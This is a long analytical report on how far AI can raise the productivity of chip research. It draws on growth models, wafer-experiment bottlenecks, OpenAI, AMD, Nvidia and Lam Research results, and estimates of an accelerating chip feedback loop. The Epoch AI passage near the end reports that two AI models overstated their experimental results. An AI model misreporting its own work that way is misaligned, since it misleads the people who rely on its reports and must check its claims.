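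With σ at 0.5, Jones finds that the share of research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. If machines of all kinds account for a third of research costs, making them infinitely productive at their present tasks raises the rate of progress 2.25-fold. If AI does only half of that machine work, and the rest is done by microscopes, buildings and other equipment that doesn't improve, the gain is 1.44-fold. A tenfold gain is possible only if machines also take over about half of the tasks that people do now.

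### Automation that continues

In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, a single round of automation raises research output but doesn't permanently raise the growth rate, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. The result changes if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The same staff then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and the output of a fixed number of researchers keeps growing at a rate of

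*x* ÷ (1 − σ)

where *x* is the fraction of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. This holds as long as machine work is plentiful.

Research effort on chips has to grow by 6.8% a year to keep transistor counts on their old path. If σ is 0.3, AI would have to take over 4.8% of the remaining human tasks every year to supply that growth. At that rate, people would be doing about 13% of today's tasks after 43 years. If σ is 0.5, AI would have to take over only 3.4% a year. If machines eventually do every task, the number of researchers no longer limits progress, and growth in the model explodes.

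### Jones and Tonetti's growth paths

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied automation in several US industries over the past 40 to 70 years. They estimate that businesses as a whole automated 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 3.2% in software publishing and 4.2% in computers and electronics, which includes chips. A rate of 4.8% would be faster than any of these, although the estimates are for producing goods and services, not for research.

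In their model, either people or machines can do a task, and a firm switches to machines once they become cheaper. Both cost the same at that point, so switching brings no immediate gain. The benefit comes later because machines improve faster than people, by 3.6 percentage points a year in the business sector. Without new automation after 1950, the sector would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, because machines would have kept improving only the tasks they already did, while the tasks left to people improved more slowly.

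Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily businesses can replace labor with capital. They also cite the share of business income that went to computers, which fell from around 4.3% to 3% between about 2000 and the early 2020s, although computing power grew enormously. If σ is below 1, that share should fall as computing power grows. With σ at 0.3 and other inputs unchanged, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%, since software makes up about 2% of GDP. Free machine labor for a third of the economy would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

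They then let automation affect research as well as production. Cheaper production leaves more money for research, which leads to better machines and then to more automation. They simulated this loop under two assumptions:

- If machines keep improving at the historical pace of the business sector, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% above the old trend.
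- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The results differ because the feedback loop is stronger in the second case. In the first, a permanent 1% increase in research spending eventually raises output by 0.95%, so each round of the loop is slightly smaller than the one before. In the second, it raises output by about 2%, so the rounds grow. Because 0.95% is so close to 1%, slightly different assumptions would lead to an explosion in the first case too, though a slow one.

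In the first case, it makes little difference to growth for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or people must always do 3% of them. Slow human steps hold growth back for decades, even if machines eventually take them over.

The historical estimates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated, a method of measurement they call "heroic". If the true automation rate was half their estimate, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in the business sector drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The figures have also changed. The advantage was 5 points in a February 2026 talk, as summarized by Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*. By May, projected growth for 2040 in the faster case had risen from nearly 10% to 13%, according to Charles Jones's (2026) slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

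The model uses the same mix of tasks for research as for the rest of the economy, so it can't show whether a chip laboratory has more slow steps than average.

### What chip research spends on slow steps

According to BCG and SIA, chip design and design software took about 56% of the industry's R&D spending in 2019, process development 16% and equipment 9%. Moris and Rhodes's figures for US companies separate labor from other costs. Both splits give only rough ceilings on what AI could do, because designers also pay for test chips and factory engineers spend part of the day at a desk.

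| What becomes free | Share of costs | Highest output if σ = 0 | If σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chip design and its software | 56% | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 5.2 times |
| All research labor at equipment makers | 58% | 2.4 times | 3.5 times | 5.7 times |
| All research labor at chip makers | 66% | 2.9 times | 4.7 times | 8.7 times |
| All research labor and half of other costs at chip makers | 83% | 5.9 times | 13 times | 35 times |

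If no research task can substitute for another, making labor free would raise a chip maker's research output only about threefold, enough to replace about 16 years of growth in research effort. A much larger gain would also require cheaper experiments.

The first row is optimistic because it is based on the assumption that savings in design pay for work elsewhere, but a company that only designs chips has no factory to spend them on. Free design would also improve performance more than transistor density.

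Physical experiments are expensive partly because of the machines. A $150 million lithography machine used for five years costs about $82,000 a day, excluding power, maintenance and staff. A pilot line, used to test a new process before mass production, needs many more machines. At an illustrative average of $5 million each, 120 of them would cost $600 million.

Companies rarely publish what a test wafer costs. If one costs $10,000 to process, a team that runs 1,000 a year spends $10 million on them, as much as it would spend on 100 engineers at $100,000 each. AI could make engineers far more productive without making the wafers any cheaper.

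Much of the work that depends on wafers is process development. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), written by engineers at the US equipment maker Lam Research, describes one example. To develop a process that uses plasma, or electrically charged gas, skilled engineers adjust the machine's settings until the result on the wafer is acceptable. Computer algorithms struggle to predict the result with atomic accuracy because experimental data cost so much to collect. Slow wafer experiments therefore also limit the AI that is supposed to speed up the work around them.

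Process integration needs wafers too, because the steps affect one another. *Reliability Analysis of Semiconductor Material Processing for Advanced Integrated Circuit Chip Manufacturing* explains that a small error that is harmless at one step can become harmful after a later one. Some defects appear only after a circuit has switched billions of times, so engineers have to finish the chip and run it to find them. New materials and machines also need physical tests, and even designers have to wait for the finished chip to confirm that it works.

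Spending more allows more experiments to run at once, but doesn't make each one finish sooner. The ceiling formula also applies to time if *s* is the share of time saved and the steps must happen in sequence. Suppose a test takes 16 weeks in the factory and engineers need another four weeks to analyze it and plan the next one. If AI made the analysis and planning instant, the cycle would be at most 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25 times as fast.

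Chip companies have so far kept these costs affordable partly by sharing them. An analyst once warned that their R&D spending was growing by 12% a year and their sales by only 6%, and that R&D would reach 40% of sales by 2020. According to TechInsights' *The R&D Crisis redux*, collaboration and mergers prevented this. Semiconductor Digest reports that chip companies spent $80.5 billion on R&D in 2021, or 13.1% of sales. But TechInsights sees little room for more mergers because so few companies still develop the most advanced processes.

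### Research that depends more on machines

AI changes the mix of research costs as well as their total, since it runs on expensive computers. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They compared models from the same period to estimate how computing and team skill affected accuracy, and calculated that a company doing this research should spend 29–44% of its budget on computing. By comparison, equipment accounts for 3–20% of research spending in most areas of US science and engineering.

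Research that uses more capital can grow faster because companies can keep adding machines as the economy grows, while the number of researchers depends on population. In Besiroglu and colleagues' model, suppose that 1% more capital raises research output by κ% and 1% more researchers raise it by γ%. If the workforce grows at a rate *n*, technology eventually grows at

*n* × (κ + γ) ÷ (β − κ)

where β is the diminishing-returns parameter. They set γ at 0.4 and β at 0.5. With *n* at 1%, raising κ from 0.04 to 0.2 raises growth from about 1% to 2% a year. This corresponds to an increase in capital's share of research costs from 9% to a third. Their own estimate is similar. If all US research came to depend on computing as much as computer vision does, productivity growth would rise to 2.1–2.4% a year, from an average of 1.2% since 1948.

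The size of this gain depends heavily on β. If γ is 0.4, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy corresponds to a β of about 1.4. The same increase in κ then raises growth by about half instead of doubling it.

The gain also depends on σ, which Besiroglu and colleagues assume to be 1. The computing power of the AI chips sold each year has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, a continuous rate of 92%. If σ is 1 and chip research used a steady share of computing that grew at this rate, computing alone would raise research output by the required 6.8% a year, even if 1% more computing raised output by just 0.074%. With σ at 0.3, output would soon reach the ceiling despite the same growth in computing.

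Besiroglu and colleagues tested this assumption on their data and found values close to 1, but their method uses an approximation that is most accurate near 1. Their data also come from computer-vision experiments, which run entirely on computers, so they show how well computing replaces researchers but not how well it replaces experiments on physical wafers. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that computing may help less where data are scarce, although they expect companies to collect more data when a problem is valuable enough. Their results are probably a better guide to chip design than to process development.

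### Ways around the slow steps

The ceiling formula treats the slow steps as fixed, but companies have a strong incentive to speed them up. The economist Dominic Coey (2026) criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model on this point in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. New ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, while Coey argues that real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks.

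In the earlier example, $70 million of each $100 million project went to slow steps. If AI makes all the other tasks free, output rises by 43%. If AI halves the number of experiments engineers need by helping them choose better ones, the project costs $65 million and output rises by 54%. Doing both cuts the cost to $35 million and nearly triples output. Using AI to save wafers can therefore be worth more to a process team than using it to save engineers' time.

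Simulation can reduce the number of wafers engineers need. *Analytics-statistics mixed training and its fitness to semisupervised manufacturing* describes a neural network that predicts the results of an etching process. The network was considerably more accurate when it was also trained on a simple physical simulation, which helps most when measurements are scarce. Engineers still need some wafers to check the predictions, because a simulation can't reveal an effect that nobody has built into it. Simulation should save the most wafers when engineers make small changes to a familiar process, and the fewest when they work with a new material.

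Coey also argues that AI may change the way new ideas depend on research effort and existing knowledge, which would make past data a poor guide. The model has no separate category for AI workers whose number can grow with investment, and no way for AI research to speed itself up. It also assumes that either a person or a machine does each task, although many people work with AI on the same task. If AI makes an engineer better at the slow steps, the limit rises even without full automation. Coey doesn't offer a competing model, so it is unclear how much these changes would add.

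Peter McCluskey, on the blog Bayesian Investor, expects AI and robots to take over the slow human steps altogether. McCluskey predicts that robots will match a typical person at general work by around 2030. The value of σ would then stop mattering for human labor, because people would no longer do the tasks that limit growth. Other limits, such as energy, would remain.

This is a strong argument for the parts of chip research that depend on manual work. Many of the R&D staff at equipment makers are technicians, and a capable robot could do much of their work. The argument is weaker for process integration, where machines already do most of the processing. A robot could reduce the time a wafer spends waiting between steps, but chemical reactions and heat treatments would still take time.

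### Disagreements about facts and about dates

McCluskey's dispute with Jones and Tonetti is mostly about timing. McCluskey expects the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario, and thinks the same model would give the higher figure if it assumed earlier automation. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once machines do every task. Full automation might not be necessary if automation advances fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can then explode despite bottlenecks.

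Coey's main objections and the disagreement over σ both concern how research works. An earlier date for human-level AI wouldn't settle whether more computing can replace a test wafer, or how many wafers a well-trained model can save. These questions may matter more for chips than the date does, because the factory steps would remain after AI had taken over the engineers' work.

Benjamin Jones suggests measuring σ directly, by varying how much work goes into each research task and observing how the result changes. A chip company could give some process teams ten times as much AI, others twice as many test wafers, and a third group both. If extra AI helped much more when teams also had extra wafers, running test wafers would be a slow step for those teams.

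## What AI has done for chip research so far

No chip company appears to have published such an experiment. Companies have published results from their own projects, mostly in chip design. A result is evidence about research productivity if it compares the cost of reaching the same improvement with and without AI. Few do, because companies usually report how much better a circuit became or how quickly a team finished.

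### Smaller circuits at OpenAI and AMD

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published some of the most detailed figures in November 2026, in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. The results for chips that companies plan to use or sell come from Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom to run language models, and from a collaboration with AMD on AMD's processors. The publication also covers open-source RISC-V processors.

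Starting in early 2025, OpenAI's engineers used GPT-4o, an early model by today's standards, to redesign circuits in Jalapeño's vector units, which do arithmetic on lists of numbers, and its matrix units, which work on tables of numbers. According to *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), one redesigned multiplier needed about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder shrank by about as much and was no slower. OpenAI estimates that all the AI changes together reduced cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit.

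Cell area is the space taken up by standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that software assembles into larger ones. It excludes large blocks of memory, so the percentage saving for the whole chip is smaller. If the matrix unit's cells covered 30% of the chip, for example, a 10% reduction would free 3% of the chip's area.

OpenAI's engineers tested the finished chips and confirmed that the redesigned circuits calculate correctly. The tests couldn't establish how much space the redesign saved, because that depends on a comparison with a version that OpenAI never manufactured.

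These savings would not appear in Moore's law, because a smaller adder does the same job with fewer or smaller transistors and doesn't raise the number that fit on a chip. Designers could still raise performance by filling the freed space with more matrix circuits, which would give 11% more arithmetic from the same area (1 ÷ 0.9). TSMC plans to increase logic density by 9% a year, and at that rate manufacturing improvements would take about 14 months to provide the same gain. The manufacturing gain would apply to every circuit on the chip, though, not just the ones the AI redesigned.

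For AMD, OpenAI's models rewrote the code that describes important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor. AMD's engineers had already optimized these blocks heavily. The best of the new versions scored 14% better on a combined measure of power, performance and area. Gains were below 10% for blocks of AMD's next flagship central processor. The combined score can improve through lower power consumption alone, so the 14% figure does not measure a gain in density.

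AMD has included some of the changes in a chip design it recently sent for manufacture, which suggests it trusts them, and it is saving others for later versions. But the measurements come from the design stage, and as of November 2026 they had not been confirmed on finished AMD chips.

OpenAI also estimates that the project achieved about a year of normal design progress in under five months, which would make it at least 2.4 times as fast. This is closer to a measure of research productivity than the 14% figure, because it compares the time needed to reach the same result with and without AI. However, the "year" is a judgment about how long AMD's engineers would have taken on their own, and no second team did the work without AI.

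The estimate also leaves out the cost of computing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that its models found improvements to its own chip that would have taken human designers weeks. He described the method as taking components that people had already optimized and using the models to "just pour compute into it" (Briefly, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*). If that computing costs as much as the engineers' time it replaces, the improvement arrives sooner but output per dollar stays the same.

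### Nine months to tape-out

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the Jalapeño chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of its type. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, puts this at half the typical development time. OpenAI attributed the speed partly to AI, but also to Broadcom's experience in turning designs into manufacturable chips and to close cooperation between OpenAI's software and hardware teams.

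The length of the project depends on where the count begins. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, published in their newsletter SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out, which puts tape-out in autumn 2025. A nine-month count would start in early 2025, when the engineers began using GPT-4o, so both figures can be right. SemiAnalysis considers the project proof that AI speeds up chip design, but it also points out that OpenAI spent a lot of money, made pragmatic design choices and had an exceptionally good team, so the schedule might have been short even without AI.

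Engineers had sample Jalapeño chips running in the laboratory by June 2026, and OpenAI planned to start using the chip in its data centers by the end of the year. That would be about 13 months after tape-out, compared with the nine months before it. If design normally takes 18 months and everything after it takes 13, halving the design time shortens the project from 31 months to 22, making it about 1.4 times as fast.

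OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the finished chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt at peak load as the Nvidia systems it was compared with, and that its total response times were 1.7 to 3.6 times shorter. SemiAnalysis wrote the benchmark, which covered three publicly available language models, and ran it with OpenAI's engineers in OpenAI's laboratory. OpenAI calculated work per watt from each chip's official power rating, which was 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 watts for the Nvidia chips.

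These results confirm the design is good but are weak evidence about how much AI contributed to it. OpenAI attributes most of the advantage to planning the chip, its memory and its network together around how language models work. Human architects could have made that choice without AI. A chip for running language models can also leave out functions that a more general processor needs.

AI also helped after the Jalapeño chip was made, by writing programs for it. For selected parts of one language model, these programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as programs written by experts. Engineers can repeat this kind of research as often as they like because it needs no new wafers. It makes existing chips more useful but doesn't help engineers make new ones.

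### Circuits and cell layouts at Nvidia

Nvidia's AI program PrefixRL learns by trial and error to arrange arithmetic circuits so that they are fast enough while using little area and power. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes a 64-bit adder designed by PrefixRL that takes up 25% less area than one from standard design software. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, calls the program's circuits "bizarre" and estimates that they are generally 20–30% better than human designs.

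Circuits designed by AI already work in finished chips. Nvidia reported in 2022 that its Hopper processors contained nearly 13,000 copies of such circuits. Gains of this sort are therefore several years old and already account for part of the industry's recent progress.

A second program, NVCell, draws the layouts of standard cells. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, this used to take eight engineers about ten months, but NVCell does it overnight on a single graphics processor. Its layouts are as good as those drawn by people, or better. This is strong evidence of higher productivity, since the same task now costs almost nothing.

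The task is also a small part of designing a chip. Eight engineers working for ten months do 6.7 engineer-years of work. If a leading processor takes 300 engineers three years, or 900 engineer-years, the saving is 0.7%, equal to about six weeks of the usual growth in research effort.

Faster cell layout may be worth more than the wages it saves. A cell's layout depends on the rules of the manufacturing process, such as the minimum distance between wires. A process team considering a new rule could see by the next morning how it would change every cell. Engineers who adjust process and design rules together could then compare more combinations before making a wafer.

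Some gains credited to AI design tools probably come from the manufacturing process instead. Enthusiastic accounts credit Synopsys's AI design software with making chips on Samsung's 2-nanometer process 12% faster, 25% more power-efficient and 5% smaller. In 2023, Samsung gave the same three figures for that process's improvement over its 3-nanometer process.

### Inventing chip architectures

An architect decides how a chip is organized, for example which kinds of units it has and how they share memory. In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, Nvidia researcher Sankaralingam (2026) argues that most of the improvement in chips now has to come from this work, because manufacturing processes improve so slowly. Sankaralingam estimates that a large company seriously considers only 50 to 100 structurally different designs per generation.

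To find out whether AI could produce more, Sankaralingam gave language models problems that human architects had recently solved. One model read the first three pages of a conference paper and extracted the problem without the solution. Another proposed five solutions. A third then read the full paper and judged whether each proposal matched the published idea and whether it was viable. The 95 papers produced 475 attempts, each taking 10 to 20 minutes. The third model judged that 232 matched the published mechanism and 239 were different but viable.

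Sankaralingam gives the success rate as 95%, although 471 out of 475 is 99%. Another passage describes 165 attempts and puts the share that rediscovered the published solution at 32%, not about half. These discrepancies matter less than the leniency of the test. If a judge accepts nearly every proposal, we can't use its approval to decide which ones are worth building. The judge was also an AI model, and nobody built a chip to check its verdicts.

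The models also had an advantage because they were given the problems, which the original researchers first had to notice. A paper's opening pages usually describe its solution too, though Sankaralingam checked by hand that the extracted problems didn't reveal it. Some of the papers may have been in the training data as preprints. Sankaralingam concludes that the scarce skill in architecture is finding the right problem. If so, solving problems faster will add little until AI can also find good ones.

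The more useful evidence is on how AI speeds up the work of testing ideas. Within hours, an AI agent programmed eight new methods for managing a chip's cache, a small and fast memory. Sankaralingam says this would traditionally take months. Other agents turned research papers into working performance models in under 20 minutes, which would take a person weeks. Architects spend much of their time programming simulations like these, so speeding that up could raise their output considerably.

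Sankaralingam proposes a system that would start with 10,000 ideas a week, run detailed simulations of about 20, and move one or two toward use in a chip. Even one or two a week is far more than a company could afford to build, so most of them would have to wait for a later chip.

### Process and materials research

Better design can compensate for slower progress in manufacturing for a while, but it can't make transistors smaller. Shrinking them depends on process engineers and materials researchers, and there is much less evidence that AI has made them more productive.

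The clearest measurement is from 2023, when Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research had engineers and algorithms compete to develop a process for etching a deep, narrow hole through a layer of silicon dioxide. Players chose machine settings, such as gas flows, pressure and power, and then saw the shape of the resulting hole. A computer simulation stood in for the machine, so every player faced the same problem. Each attempt cost an imaginary $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch of attempts cost another $1,000. The player who met the target at the lowest total cost won.

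The best human player, a senior engineer, needed $105,000. The three algorithms used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. They had no built-in knowledge of plasma physics, and when they started from scratch, they beat the engineer in fewer than 5% of attempts. Most attempts wasted money on settings that an engineer would have ruled out immediately.

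The engineer got close to the target quickly but spent a lot on small corrections, which the algorithms handled better. When the engineer did the early work and handed the results to an algorithm at the best moment, the typical total cost fell to $52,000. An earlier handover left the algorithm with too little information, and a later one meant paying for corrections that the algorithm could have made more cheaply.

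This experiment measured the cost of reaching a fixed goal, which most of the design results leave out. Halving that cost doubles research productivity for the task. But the task was only one of hundreds of steps in the process, and a simulation may not include a real machine's drift and measurement errors. The cost also covered only experiments, not salaries.

The result is more than three years old, and the algorithms' main weakness was a lack of background knowledge. Today's language models know much of the relevant plasma physics, so they might take over part of the engineer's early work too. Public tests of this on real wafers are hard to find. The neural network that predicts etching results with the help of a physical simulation is a step toward this, but accurate predictions are useful only if engineers then run fewer wafers. Equipment makers and chip manufacturers treat their development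 costs as trade secrets, so they may have made larger gains than they have published.

A widely reported 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student claimed that discoveries and patents increased greatly after a company introduced AI in its materials research laboratory. MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data or findings, so the paper should not count as evidence either way.

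### What the gains are worth

The AMD result can be expressed in years of growth in research effort. Suppose that this kind of circuit optimization makes up 10% of the cost of chip research, and that its cost fell by as much as its duration, a factor of 2.4. If the savings pay for more research of every kind, total output rises to

1 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10 ÷ 2.4) ≈ 1.06

times its previous level. Research effort normally grows by 6.8% a year, so a gain of 6% replaces a little under one year of growth.

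The 10% share is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table repeats the calculation for other results and shares. The larger shares are BCG and SIA's figures for whole branches of chip research, so those rows show what would follow if a result from one task held for every task in the branch.

| Gain | Share of research cost | Rise in total output | Growth in effort replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
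| Standard-cell layout becomes free (Nvidia) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1 years |
| Etch development costs half as much (Lam Research) | 10%, assumed | 5% | 0.8 years |
| Circuit optimization costs 2.4 times less (AMD) | 10%, assumed | 6% | 0.9 years |
| All process and equipment research costs half as much | 25% | 14% | 2.0 years |
| All chip design and its software cost 2.4 times less | 56% | 49% | 5.8 years |
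| Both of the last two together | 81% | 82% | 8.8 years |

The last row is close to the most generous reading of the published results, and even that would be a one-off gain, offsetting about nine years of decline. The first three rows are closer to what companies have demonstrated. To offset the decline permanently, AI would have to deliver a new gain like the one at AMD slightly more than once a year. This is possible, since models keep improving, but nobody has yet published a series of such gains from the same company.

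### From optimizing to inventing

AI is well suited to redesigning an adder because the adder's function is fixed and software can score every attempt within minutes. The same is largely true of tuning an etch recipe in a simulator. But someone looking for a new transistor material must first decide what is worth trying, and much of the long-run progress in chips has depended on such decisions.

Epoch AI tested this ability in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to try to invent an AI training method as good as one people had recently developed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

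One task isn't enough to judge how well AI invents things, and these models may soon be as outdated as GPT-4o is now. But all the experiments ran on computers, so slow factories can't explain the shortfall. The exaggerated reports would be a bigger problem in chip manufacturing than in software. It's easy to rerun a program to check a false claim, but checking one about a new process can tie up a factory for months.

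Better evidence would have to come from the companies. For process research, the most useful figure would be the cost, including computing, of reaching a fixed target on real wafers, compared between teams randomly assigned to work with or without AI. For design, a company could publish the staff time and computing used for each of its chips over several years, along with how often it had to correct and remanufacture one. It isn't possible to separate the effect of AI from that of a good team using a single fast project such as Jalapeño, but it might be with 20 projects from the same company.

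If AI doubled the output of process research and researchers didn't duplicate each other's work more than before, the industry's growth in transistor density would at first double too, from about 9% to 18% a year. TSMC's plans up to 2029 contain no such jump. But manufacturers settle the main features of a process years before production starts, so much of this planning predates current AI models. A return to faster growth would probably become visible only in the generations after 2029.

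## Whether better chips could speed up their own improvement

AI models run on chips, so better chips make it cheaper to use AI for chip research. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on AI models that do this research. If the next generation of chips does twice as much computing per dollar, the same budget runs twice as many AI researchers, who can then work on the generation after that. In the earlier calculations, the additional research effort came from larger budgets or better AI software, whereas here it comes from progress in chips.

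Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, as Chan and colleagues point out. But people did most of the research, and better chips didn't increase the number of researchers. The feedback loop becomes much stronger if AI does nearly all the research, because better chips can then run more AI.

### When progress accelerates

The idea production function used for Moore's law also describes this loop:

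growth rate of *A* = α × *A*^(−β) × *S*^λ

Here *A* is computing per dollar and *S* is research effort. If AI does all the research on a fixed budget, *S* is proportional to *A*, so *S* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this gives

growth rate of *A* = α × *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and chips improve faster as they get better. The growth rate stays constant if the two are equal and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research, *r*, equal λ ÷ β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues derive the same condition for AI software.

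With the Moore's law values of λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.8. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, so the next doubling takes 57% as long. If the first takes two years, the next four take about 14 months, 8 months, 4.5 months and 11 weeks. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 4.7 years. That is impossible, and the formula stops being realistic well before then, because the 11-week doubling is shorter than the time an advanced wafer spends in the factory.

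How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, not just on their ratio. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1 also gives an *r* of 5, but each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. With the US economy's β of 3.4 and a λ of 1, each doubling would take about five times as long as the one before.

### Why falling research productivity doesn't rule this out

*r* was about 5 while research productivity fell eighteenfold. The fall means that β is above zero, but acceleration only requires β to be smaller than λ.

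With λ at 1, each doubling of the technology lowers research productivity by 13%. If research effort doubles at the same time, the growth rate is multiplied by 2 × 0.87 ≈ 1.74, the same factor as before. Progress would therefore accelerate even as research productivity kept falling.

Research capacity grew only as fast as companies expanded their research budgets. If it had grown in proportion to transistor counts, it would have risen about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the industry needed only an 18-fold increase.

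### Forethought's estimate

The research organization Forethought has estimated *r* for a future in which AI does all the thinking in chip research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe their work as a rough research note. They start from an *r* of about 5, which counts every research input, and adjust it in three steps:

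- AI supplies thinking but not machines or wafers. They assume that thinking makes up 60% of research inputs, which lowers *r* to 3.
- Better chips can run more copies of an AI model, and they also make it affordable to train a more capable one. If each effect doubles AI's research output, *r* rises to 6.
- The easiest improvements run out over time, which lowers *r* to perhaps 4.

They would lower their estimate of *r* somewhat further because experts think current chip technology is nearing its limits, but they still expect it to be comfortably above 1. They put the probability that chip progress would accelerate at very roughly 65%.

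The table shows the pace of progress these steps imply, using λ = 1 and β = 0.2, except in the last row, where β = 0.3.

| Assumption | *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| All research inputs grow with computing per dollar | 5 | 57% |
| Only thinking grows | 3 | 76% |
| Better chips also lead to more capable models | 6 | 50% |
| Easy improvements run out | 4 | 54% |

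The 65% applies only once AI has taken over all the thinking, and it leaves out regulation and other human obstacles. If there is a 50% chance of such automation by a certain date, the chance of acceleration by then is at most about a third.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact share of thinking. Labor makes up 58–66% of research costs at US chip and equipment makers, so 60% is a reasonable estimate for thinking, although some of that labor is hands-on work. If thinking were only 30% of research and better chips didn't lead to more capable models, *r* would be 1.5. Reducing it by another third to account for ideas being used up would bring it to 1, where progress no longer accelerates.

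### Where the first number comes from

The starting value of 5 comes from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which models how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of mental work to being able to automate all of it. Davidson divided the growth rate of computing per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research, meaning all the research done up to a given year. The research figures are Bloom and colleagues' narrow estimate, adjusted for prices and extended beyond 2015.

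| Period | Growth of cumulative research per year | Growth of computing per dollar per year | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

Davidson chose the figure for graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI. It is close to the 5 implied by transistor counts, but the two estimates use some of the same research data, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

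The returns to research also declined. If *r* had stayed at 7.1 after 2008, research growth of 5.4% a year would have improved computing per dollar by 38% a year, rather than the actual 23%. Slower growth in research therefore explains about 60% of the slowdown, and lower returns explain the rest.

Adjusting for prices instead of wages probably overstates how fast research grew, which makes *r* too low. If it overstates growth by one percentage point a year, correcting for this raises the estimate for graphics processors from 5.2 to 6.4.

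A larger error could make the estimate of 5.2 too high. Dividing one growth rate by another gave a threefold overestimate for the chess program Stockfish. Correcting for an error of the same size here would reduce 5.2 to 1.7, and counting only the thinking involved in research would reduce it further, to about 1.0.

As a more recent check, TSMC expects density to grow by 9% a year, while chip research effort may be growing by between 2.4% and 6.7% a year. If cumulative research is growing at the same rate as effort, *r* is between 1.3 and 3.8 for density, or between 0.8 and 2.3 if only thinking counts. TSMC expects computation per watt at the same speed to grow by 14–18% a year, which puts *r* between 1.3 and 4.5 if only thinking counts. Shrinking transistors might therefore not be enough to sustain acceleration, but gains in energy efficiency and chip design could make up the difference.

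The price of chips affects the loop as much as their performance does. Davidson's report leaves out the possibility that strong demand for AI raises chip prices. If a new chip is twice as fast but costs twice as much, the same research budget pays for no more AI researchers than before. The loop could still continue if chip makers spent the extra profit on research.

### Experiments that better chips don't make cheaper

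Multiplying *r* by the share of thinking assumes that 1% more thinking adds 0.6% to research output, however much thinking there already is. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.

If every idea instead needs a fixed number of test wafers, *r* for thinking falls to zero once there are more ideas than the factory can test. The rate of progress then depends on how fast the number of experiments grows. With *r* at 5 for all inputs, increasing the number of experiments by 6.8% a year would support the old growth rate of about 35%, and increasing it by 10% a year would support 50%. Growth would be faster in the second case, but it wouldn't keep accelerating.

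In a middle case, with σ at 0.5, unlimited free labor would raise a chip maker's research output at most 2.9-fold if the company kept its spending on machines and test wafers unchanged. If it put all its salary savings into more machines and wafers, the limit would be 8.7-fold. The loop would then produce a burst of rapid progress that faded as the remaining ideas became harder to find.

AI software research may face a similar limit. Chan and colleagues report limited evidence that software progress can't sustain an explosion on its own if the computing needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest models. But software experiments run on chips, so better chips make them cheaper. Better chips also make simulations of new transistors cheaper, while etching and measuring a real wafer costs about as much as before. Fixed proportions would therefore restrict factory research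 more than research on software or chip design.

But a growing chip industry could pay for more test wafers from its sales, and AI could find ways to learn more from each one. Whether that is enough depends on both chip research and the rest of the economy.

### Chips, software and the wider economy

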